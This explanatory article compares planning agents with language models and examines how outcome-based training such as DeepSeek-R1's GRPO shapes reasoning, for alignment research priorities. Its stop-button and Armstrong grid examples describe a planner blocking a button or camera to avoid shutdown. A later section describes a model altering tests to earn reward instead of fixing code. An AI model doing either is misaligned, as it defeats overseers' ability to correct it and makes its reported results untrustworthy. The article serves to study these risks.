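# Systems that combine language models with planning, and what they mean for alignment research priorities

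## Language models, planning agents and the idea of a hedge

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of the words so far. A planning agent is a system that predicts the results of possible actions and picks those that score best on an objective. Language models are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, while planning agents come from robotics, control engineering and game playing. Many current systems combine the two, which matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers built much of their early theory around planning agents, and most of them moved on to language models once those became the systems people used.

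### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of n tokens, the quantity to minimise is

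loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where the last term contains the probability that the network gave to token xₙ after reading everything before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the network rated at 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it rated at 1% adds 4.6. To produce text, a program draws a token from the network's probabilities, appends it to the passage and runs the network again.

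The procedure teaches more than grammar. People who write "17 × 24 =" usually write 408 next, and people who post a broken program in a forum often get a working one in reply. To assign high probability to such continuations across millions of cases, a model has to capture some of what separates right answers from wrong ones. A good predictor of text therefore picks up many of the skills of the people who wrote it, along with their mistakes. Learning to produce what the people who wrote the training data would have produced next is called imitative learning. A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

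Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, said on Liron's podcast *Doom Debates* in 2026 that a base model's prediction of the next token directly becomes its output. A person who imitates a spoken word, by contrast, has to turn a sound into movements of the larynx.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator is probably safe because training pushes it towards behaviour that nobody could tell apart from a human's. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did, so a system that took control and let people die out would be a very bad imitation. One of the six objections they answer, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to compute. Some subroutine would make those decisions to improve accuracy, and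 control over the world might help it do so. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a subroutine would never have affected anything outside the computation that produces the prediction. A model of its effects that stops at the edge of that computation fits all past data and is simpler than one that includes Earth, so the subroutine would have no reason to act on the outside world. This reply is plausible for a pure imitator, but it is much less reassuring about a system that developers have further trained for results, because that training no longer aims at resemblance to a person.

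### The four parts of a planning agent

A planning agent needs no human example of the behaviour it produces. It has four parts. The objective scores outcomes. The world model is a learned predictor of the next state or observation, given the history and an action. Search generates candidate sequences of actions and compares them, often using a tree search, which explores branching sequences and spends more effort on the promising branches. The value estimate is a learned guess of how well things will turn out from a given state, which the agent uses to account for what happens beyond the point where the search stops.

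Chess programs show the division of labour. The objective is to win, and the rules of the game determine the position that follows each move. Programmers can write these rules in, whereas other planners need a learned world model. The program searches through replies and counter-replies, and where it runs out of time, it evaluates the position it has reached.

The agent follows one rule: choose the action sequence whose predicted results score highest. Write r(s) for the score of a state and V(s) for the value estimate. For a candidate sequence of T actions the world model predicts the states s₁ to s_T, and the search looks for the sequence that maximises

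r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_T) + V(s_T)

The agent usually carries out only the first action in its plan, observes what happens, and then plans again. To compare actions, it needs predictions about many that it will never take. Cohen and Hutter write that a model used to select actions must be able to evaluate any action under consideration.

### The robot and the stop button

Consider a robot on a small grid. It earns 10 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point per step. A person stands nearby with a stop button and, with probability p, will press it just as the robot completes its last step, which costs the robot the 10 points. The direct route takes four steps. Another route takes six, because the robot first pushes a crate in front of the button, after which nobody can press it. The expected scores are

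direct route: 10 × (1 − p) − 4 = 6 − 10p

blocking route: 10 − 6 = 4

If the person never presses the button, the direct route scores 6 and the blocking route scores 4. If the probability of a press is one in ten, the direct route still scores higher, 5 to 4. Above one in five, the search picks the blocking route, and at one in two the blocking route scores 4 and the direct route 1. So the more likely the person is to intervene, the more the robot gains by preventing it. The button enters the calculation only as something that lowers the chance of getting 10 points, and the program contains no hostility or concept of disobedience.

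A designer could repair this case by giving the robot the same 10 points when the person presses. The direct route is then worth 6 whatever p is, and blocking never improves the score. But the number has to be exactly right. With 11 points, the direct route would be worth 6 + p, and routes that provoke the person into pressing would start to score better.

The programmer and AI-safety funder Jaan Tallinn wanted toy models of this kind so that people could discuss the problem without loaded words such as "autonomy" or "consciousness". Stuart Armstrong (2015) described one in *A toy model of the control problem*. His robot can push six blocks into a hole, but its designers intend it to push in only one. A second program watches through a camera and switches the robot off as soon as a block appears in the hole. The robot gets a reward of 1 at the end if a block registers as being in the hole,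 but because of noise each block registers with a probability of only 0.99. The expected reward is therefore 0.99 for one block, 0.9999 for two and 0.999999999999 for six. If the robot's model includes the camera and the second program, the best plan is to push one block in front of the camera, push the others into the hole and push that one in last. This plan's expected reward is just under 0.01 higher than that of the intended behaviour, so it is worthwhile as long as any penalty for the extra steps is smaller than the gain.

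Readers of Armstrong's post objected that a sensible designer would simply penalise extra blocks. That is true of this grid, but the missing penalty is obvious only because the example is small. In a realistic task, a designer may not see which term is missing.

### Learning with and without a world model

Another reader argued that someone would surely notice the robot drifting towards the wrong behaviour before it had pushed in all six blocks. That depends on how the robot learns. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Model-free reinforcement learning does this without predicting what an action will do to the world. One common version learns a table or network of Q-values, which Armstrong's later *Toy model of the AI control problem* defines as the expected reward for taking a certain action in a certain state and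 acting optimally afterwards. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, which the system can use to work out consequences in advance.

*AI Risk Demos*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, compares the two approaches on Armstrong's grid. DQN, a type of model-free learner known for playing Atari games, learned to block the camera after perhaps 100,000 trials, and anyone watching could see the habit form. Branwen argues that a tree search over a model of the grid could find the same plan before the robot moved. The change could also be abrupt. With 1,000 search iterations, a planner might usually return an acceptable route, and with 10,000 it might usually return the blocking one. It might also look safe until somebody improved its world model to include the overseer. Branwen offers these numbers as illustrations, not measurements, but the reasoning holds, and a planner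 can come to block the camera without a period of visible trial and error.

A system can have a world model without searching when it acts. DreamerV3 learns a world model and uses its predictions to train a policy, the rule that maps a situation to an action. Once training ends, the policy acts without looking ahead. *ARYA* (2026) credits DreamerV3 with mastering more than 150 tasks using a single algorithm.

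Safety researchers developed their early theories with planners and reward-driven game players in mind. Byrnes recalls that in the 2010s AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, and the Atari agents were in the news, and that people who had worked with such algorithms found them ruthless. He says expectations softened when the field switched to imitative learning. This is one participant's memory, but the technical papers are consistent with it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) still deals with an agent that maximises a utility function, and aims to suppress the agent's likely incentive to manipulate the people who revise that function. It cites literature on topics such as the "stop button", the "off switch" and "corrigibility", which roughly means a system's openness to correction.

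### A planner without a language model

Work on planners continued after language models began to get most of the public attention. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design in 2022, first in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) and four months later at length in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The design has six modules, which include the four parts of a planning agent. A cost module contains the objective, as a fixed "intrinsic cost", and the value estimate, as a trainable "critic" that predicts future cost. A world model predicts the states that would follow from proposed actions, and an actor searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. The remaining modules handle perception, memory and switching between tasks. LeCun offers a way to combine these parts but does not claim to have invented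 them. He notes that control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control.

The intrinsic cost can include a penalty for breaking hard-coded constraints on behaviour, so a designer could try to make the system respect a stop button this way. The designer would then have to specify the cost correctly. In Armstrong's grid, a 1% flaw in the reward signal was enough to defeat the designers' intention.

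LeCun regards the world model as the most complex piece. Much of the future is unpredictable, and much of what can't be predicted doesn't matter. A driver has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the leaves on the trees beside the road. To handle this, LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into a representation (a long array of numbers), and a predictor forecasts the representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a model that learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant, without trying to reconstruct every detail.

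Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, turned this idea into a working robot controller at Meta. They first trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video, which contained no record of any robot's actions. They hid patches of each clip and trained the system to predict the representation of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network of about 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of robot arm video from a public dataset called Droid. Given the current frame's representation, the arm's position and an action, this network predicts the representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. Each action consists of seven numbers that give the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The training data included no rewards and no labels showing whether an attempt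 succeeded or failed.

To set a task, the user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

‖ predicted representation after T actions − representation of the goal image ‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between two arrays of numbers. The search uses the cross-entropy method: it draws several hundred candidates at random, keeps the best ones, draws new candidates from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats. The arm carries out the first action and the program plans again. With 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, one action took 16 seconds of computing on a single graphics card.

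Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. They mainly compared it with Octo, a robot model trained on over a million recorded trajectories, which they trained further to imitate the human operators in all of Droid. The table shows success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) | Octo (imitation) |
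|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did better wherever the arm had to handle an object, though only slightly when moving the box. The figures are rough. Picking up and placing a box includes a grasp, yet it succeeded more often than grasping alone, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The two systems also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment does not show that planning caused the whole gap.

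A separate comparison isolates the value of abstract prediction somewhat better. The researchers ran the same search method with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, in place of V-JEPA 2-AC. Choosing each action took 4 minutes, even though the search considered a tenth as many candidates. The arm reached its target in 80% of trials but failed every attempt to pick up and place an object.

V-JEPA 2-AC has an objective, a world model and a search, but no value estimate. In the comparison with Cosmos, the search looked only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres. To pick up a cup and put it elsewhere, the arm must first move away from the position shown in the goal image, and a short search that only measures distance to that image will not find such a path. The researchers therefore supplied two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it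 near its destination, and switched between goals on a fixed schedule. People thus did some of the planning that a value estimate or a longer search would otherwise have done. Longer searches are hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Later work addresses this by adding a second, coarser predictor. For example, *vjepa2-hwm*, an independent reimplementation of one such method, forecasts waypoints up to 4 seconds ahead. V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to camera placement, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before settling on one.

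A planner that looks only this far ahead cannot find a plan that disables a camera first and collects a reward later. The worry from the stop-button example applies to planners that look far enough ahead and have a world model that includes the people in charge.

### What a hedge is, and what this one insures against

An investor hedges by holding something that will pay off if the main investment fails. In alignment research, a hedge is work that prepares for the possibility that future AI will not resemble today's language models. If planning agents replaced language models, findings about how models that imitate text behave might not transfer, and developers would need results about objectives, search and stop buttons. A funder who gives that outcome, say, a one in four chance has a reason to pay for some of this work now, because the research takes years and would not be ready in time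 if it started only when it was needed. The drawback is that the same researchers would have less time to study current models.

The same project can be a hedge for one person and a main bet for another. Byrnes works on reward functions for future agents that learn by reinforcement and plan with world models, because he expects such agents to arrive. He also encourages others to keep studying the safety of language models. A funder who thinks he is probably wrong could still support his work as a hedge.

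Insurance is taken out before an event, and it has become harder to assume that this event is still in the future. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the study of agents and the study of language models as two fields that are coming together. It defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the program that calls the model in a loop, runs its tools and returns the results to it. However, calling a system an agent does not establish that it plans. Under the textbook's definition, an agent acts, observes the effect and uses the feedback to adapt, and a system can do all of that without predicting the results of several alternatives and comparing them on an objective.

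It is more informative to look for the parts of a planning agent. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on whether a final answer is correct, place them inside tree searches, and use them to predict what an action will do. A hybrid system has a pretrained language model at its core and at least one working part of a planning agent. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitation even after such reinforcement learning. If he is right, the planning parts add little, and research on planning agents is still a hedge against a future shift toward them. If the planning parts already decide much of what hybrid systems do, some of that shift has happened, and the research applies to systems people use now.

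## DeepSeek-R1: what training on outcomes adds to a language model

Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards a whole attempt for its result, such as a correct answer or passing tests. It gives a language model an objective, one of the four parts of a planning agent, but only during training. OpenAI used it on a large scale for its o1 model in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 in competition mathematics, and published its weights and a detailed account of its training. Both are reasoning models, which learn from outcomes to write out their working at length (a chain of thought) before they answer. Because DeepSeek explained its method, R1 is a good case for studying how much of a model's ability comes from outcome-based training and how much from its earlier training on text.

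### One training step

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no human solutions to copy. The algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats five operations.

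1. The training program picks 32 questions whose answers a computer can check, in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A template tells it to put its reasoning first and its final answer last.
3. A set of rules scores every answer. For a maths problem the rules compare the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem they run the code on test cases. Keeping to the template also earns credit, but the content of the reasoning has no effect on the score.
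4. Within each group of 16, the program converts scores into advantages, where advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
5. The program adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, subject to a penalty for moving far from a reference model.

In a smaller group of 8 answers, 2 of them correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, ignoring the template. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then favours every step in the two correct answers, including any mistaken ones, because the score applies to the whole answer. Correct answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so a single correct answer among 16 would get +3.87. If the answers in a group are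 all right or all wrong, no score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

The quantity that the update maximises is the average over the group of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A] − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

A is the advantage. The ratio ρ is the probability that the updated model gives an answer, divided by the probability that the model gave it when the answer was generated. Clipping limits how far one batch can push that ratio. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. DeepSeek set β to 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the newest version every 400 steps, so for most of the run the penalty kept R1-Zero close to a recent version of itself rather than to V3-Base.

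An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially hard when the reasoning is long, since a model may later retract what it wrote at the start. GRPO replaces this value estimate with the group's average score, which it uses as its baseline.

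The trained model answers a question by writing one token after another, as a base model does. No separate program scores alternatives or looks ahead, and DeepSeek abandoned an attempt to add tree search. Any planning the model does while answering has to happen inside the network or in the text it writes.

### The gains, and the self-checking

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in stages. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, trained the result on outcomes, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 selected samples, and ended with another round of reinforcement learning. That last round also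 rewarded answers that neural networks judged helpful and harmless. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the earlier stages had to make the reasoning solid before DeepSeek could safely add these less reliable rewards.

The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
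|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition maths) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

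Gains are large in mathematics, where a rule can check the answer and DeepSeek had plenty of problems to train on. Software repair improved little, and DeepSeek did little outcome training there because the tests take too long to run. R1-Zero was also poor at following instructions, which its reward barely covered. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text may contain paraphrased problems from some of the older benchmarks, but scores rose by a similar amount on CNMO 2024, which took place after that text was collected.

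DeepSeek put most emphasis on a change in how R1-Zero worked. Guo and colleagues had three experts list words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Answers also grew much longer over the same run, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, so longer text may explain part of the rise.

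The company presents this self-checking as something that emerged from the right incentives. But the base model, V3-Base, may already have been capable of it, having seen a great deal of worked reasoning in pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller base model. On an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own four different things, Qwen got a negative number of people, noted that this was impossible and started again. It then ran into a contradiction, tried another approach and got the correct answer, 73. The researchers selected their examples by hand from 2,048 samples, so the behaviour may have been rare.

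### The reference model, reweighted

The penalty in GRPO suggests why outcome training might mostly bring out what is already there. Consider an idealised version of the problem. Each possible answer y has a score r(y), the reference model gives it probability π_ref(y), and we want the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The solution is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

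where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the solution to get r(y) = β log[Z π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] and substitute it into the first expression, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does better.

The ideal policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the answer's score. Two answers with the same score keep their relative odds. For example, if the reference model reaches a correct result by algebra three times as often as by trial and error, so does the ideal policy. The same applies to tone, assumptions about the reader, and anything else the score ignores. An answer with zero probability under the reference model would keep zero probability,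 however high its score.

Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, however, and a small β makes the factor enormous. Say the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds once in 1,000 tries. With β = 1, the ideal policy succeeds 0.27% of the time. With β = 0.1, it succeeds 96% of the time. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the factor is exp(1000), a number with 435 digits, and the penalty hardly limits the success rate at all. (GRPO rescales the scores, so the formula is only a guide to a real run.)

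Sampling is a much tighter limit, because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 answers contains a success only 1.6% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the question the other 98.4% of the time.

Inheritance is also less tidy in practice than in the formula. In a side experiment, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcomes without rewarding consistent language, and the model mixed languages steadily more as training went on. Under the formula, a trait that the score ignores should become more common only if it tends to accompany correct answers. Mixed-language working may have been correct more often, or the updates may have reinforced habits that happened to appear in the successful answers.

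### One try and 256 tries

Yue and colleagues set out to measure whether outcome training lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, a problem's expected contribution is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 23% in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. To reduce noise, the researchers drew n ≥ k samples per problem and counted the number of correct ones, c. They then computed the probability that k samples chosen at random from the n would include at least one correct sample, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

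The measure separates two effects that a single-try score combines. On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while a trained model always solves the first and never solves the second. With one try per problem, the trained model scores 50% on average and the base model 6%. With 256 tries per problem, the trained model still scores 50%, but the base model scores nearly 100%.

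The researchers compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7 to 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1-8B with outcome-trained versions on six maths benchmarks, and ran similar tests on programming and on maths problems with images. The trained models did better with few tries, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and generally overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 tries per problem.

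One experiment tracked a single GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. It used 2,000 training problems, 821 test problems of the same type, and MATH500, an easier set of 500 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | 256 tries | Test problems, 1 try | 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
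| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The model's single-try accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share it could solve in 256 tries fell by about 3 points. After step 150, most of the further gain was on the training problems. On the test problems, single-try accuracy rose by only another 3 points, and accuracy in 256 tries fell by more than 4 points.

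A base model might get some answers right by luck, since a maths answer is often just a number. The researchers therefore read the working for the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each model had solved 25 of these. At least one answer had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's, so luck does not explain the result.

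They also found that the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a further test, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the answers it is most likely to write itself. That test covered only two problems, so it is suggestive at best.

Keeping the trained model close to its starting point did not prevent the narrowing. When the researchers added a penalty (β = 0.001) for moving away from that starting point, single-try accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 fell well below its level without the penalty. They suspect that the pretrained model causes the narrowing. It makes learning possible by producing sensible attempts, but nearly all attempts then resemble what it would have written anyway. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, started from random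 play, so no pretrained model limited the moves it tried.

A high pass@256 is of limited use to someone who needs a single answer and cannot tell which of 256 answers is right. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use the measure only to find the limits of what a model can do. Raising a success rate from 10% to 42% changes what people can use a system for, but it is different from learning to solve a new class of problem.

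### Better sampling with no training

If outcome training mainly raises the probability of answers that are already likely under the base model, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power α, here 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

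Sampling at low temperature is a common shortcut, but it applies the power to each token separately and can give quite different results. Suppose one possible answer starts with A and has a probability of 0.4, while three start with B and have a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it usually starts with B. The power distribution takes into account the full answers that each first token can lead to. It gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so more often than not it starts with A, which leads to the single most likely answer.

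Nobody can compute the power distribution over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It then compares the two versions by their probability under the base model. It always accepts a sufficiently good rewrite and sometimes accepts a worse one. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The program does not train the model or check its answers.

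The table gives their single-try results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The GRPO version had trained on maths problems only.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

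On MATH500, low temperature alone closed two thirds of the gap between the base model and the GRPO-trained model, and power sampling closed 87% of it. On programming, power sampling scored higher than GRPO. Its outputs were also more varied, and its pass@k stayed above the GRPO model's for every k above 1. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. GRPO lowered the programming score of a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, from 21.3% to 13.4%, so outperforming GRPO there is only weak evidence for power sampling.

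Power sampling is itself a search, which matters for the comparison between language models and planners. The program generates alternatives and compares them on an objective, here the probability the base model assigns to them. Karan and Du have therefore shown that selection while the model answers can replace much of the selection that GRPO does in training, but not that the base model does as well without any selection.

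The method also takes a lot of computation, especially for long answers. It generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers that averaged 679 tokens, and by the paper's formula this multiplier grows in proportion to answer length. With the same settings, an answer of 32,768 tokens, R1-Zero's initial limit, would take more than 400 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), a follow-up, uses the model's uncertainty to guide where to resample. Still, we can't assume that sampling alone would reproduce R1, whose answers are much longer.

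In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into recurring features, to sort the reasoning of trained models into categories. They then tried to rebuild a reasoning model from a base model. The base model wrote the text, the reasoning model's signals determined which kind of reasoning step should come next, and the researchers pushed the base model towards that step by adding a corresponding vector to its internal activity. If the combined model performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, training mostly taught the reasoning model when to use skills the base model already had. How much performance they recovered depended heavily on whether the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement or by imitating another reasoning model, and they conclude that the two kinds of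 training teach fundamentally different things.

Yue and colleagues found a similar difference. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate R1's answers, a technique known as distillation. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. In that comparison, imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems the small model could solve, and outcome training did not.

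### Where training may reach further

Some of Yue and colleagues' results suggest that a trained model's solutions are not always a subset of the base model's, contrary to their main finding. Among the programming problems they list individually, the trained model solved one that its base model missed. They also compared six training algorithms. On MATH500, with 256 tries per problem, the models trained with these algorithms solved 96.4% to 97.4% of the problems, compared with 96.2% for the base model. These differences amount to a few problems at most, and longer training with GRPO reversed the advantage.

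Scale is a bigger concern. The 450-step run generated about 460,000 answers of at most 8,192 tokens each. R1-Zero's training generated nearly twelve times as many, with a limit of 32,768 tokens that was later raised to 65,536. Its accuracy jumped when the limit was raised, an effect that the 450-step run could not have shown. When the researchers raised the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, pass@k improved a little, but not enough to overtake the base model. They leave open whether still larger runs would.

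The order of the problems may matter as well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond its base. For example, suppose a hard problem needs two techniques, and the base model applies each correctly once in 1,000 tries. It gets both right about once in a million tries, so 1,024 tries would almost certainly all fail and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. But if the model first trains on easier problems that need only one technique each, until it applies each correctly 90% of the time, it will solve the hard problem 81% of the time. Each step reinforces something the model can already do, but the base model would not have solved the hard problem in any practical number of tries.

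These illustrative numbers show why the reweighting formula doesn't settle the dispute. The formula describes one round of training against a fixed reference model. DeepSeek changed the reference every 400 steps, and an improved model samples different attempts in the next round. So the studies of base models give good evidence about fairly short runs on small models but weaker evidence about long runs on large ones.

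### Ten bits of selection

Byrnes thinks that language models owe their capabilities almost entirely to imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from early 2026, he admits that this is not obvious and cites Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues in support.

Suppose a base model succeeds once in 1,000 tries and training makes success nearly certain. Training has then added log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of selection. In the reweighting formula, this is the divergence between the base model and the same model restricted to its successes. Picking out one particular 600-token answer from all strings of that length, with a vocabulary of 100,000, takes about 10,000 bits. A successful answer requires fewer, because many different strings would count as correct, but the base model must still have supplied far more than the 10 bits added by training.

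The training signal was small too. Each verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" carries at most one bit, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers provided at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining supplied 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly three million for each of those bits. This supports Byrnes, though a system can still learn a lot from a small signal. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player using only the rules of Go and the results of its own games.

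Ten bits is a reasonable figure for a hard competition problem, but it could be much too low for long agent tasks, where a model takes many actions in sequence. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the number of bits of selection required grows in proportion to the number of steps.

| Base model's success rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
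| 99% | 0.3 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 90% | 3 bits | 30 bits |
| 50% | 20 bits | 200 bits |

Thirty bits corresponds to one success in about 1.4 billion attempts. Real agents can notice and undo many of their mistakes, so the table overstates the difficulty of some tasks. But if a base model starts with a success rate that low, simple sampling will almost never find a success to reinforce, so developers have to build up to the full task with easier versions, partial rewards or demonstrations.

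How this bears on Byrnes's claim depends on whether one looks at single steps or whole tasks. At a 90% success rate, training supplies only 0.15 bits per step, and each action on its own may look like something the base model would have done, but the base model would practically never have produced the whole sequence of 200. An argument that a system is safe because it resembles the people it imitates has to hold for entire sequences, where outcome training could do most of the selecting.

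The number of bits also doesn't indicate which behaviors training selects. A base model might alter the tests instead of fixing the program in one of every 1,000 attempts at a programming task. If altering the tests earns full reward and honest fixes rarely succeed, about 10 bits of selection can make this reward hacking the model's usual behavior. So even if Byrnes is right that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's capabilities, a small amount of outcome training can determine how the model uses them.

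### The growth of outcome-based training

DeepSeek's outcome training used much less compute than pretraining. R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, and the later work on R1 took another 46,000. Guo and colleagues put the total cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3-Base uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its 16-bit peak, so R1-Zero's training took at most 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or 11% of the pretraining figure. The true share was probably a few per cent, because chips seldom run near their peak, especially when generating text.

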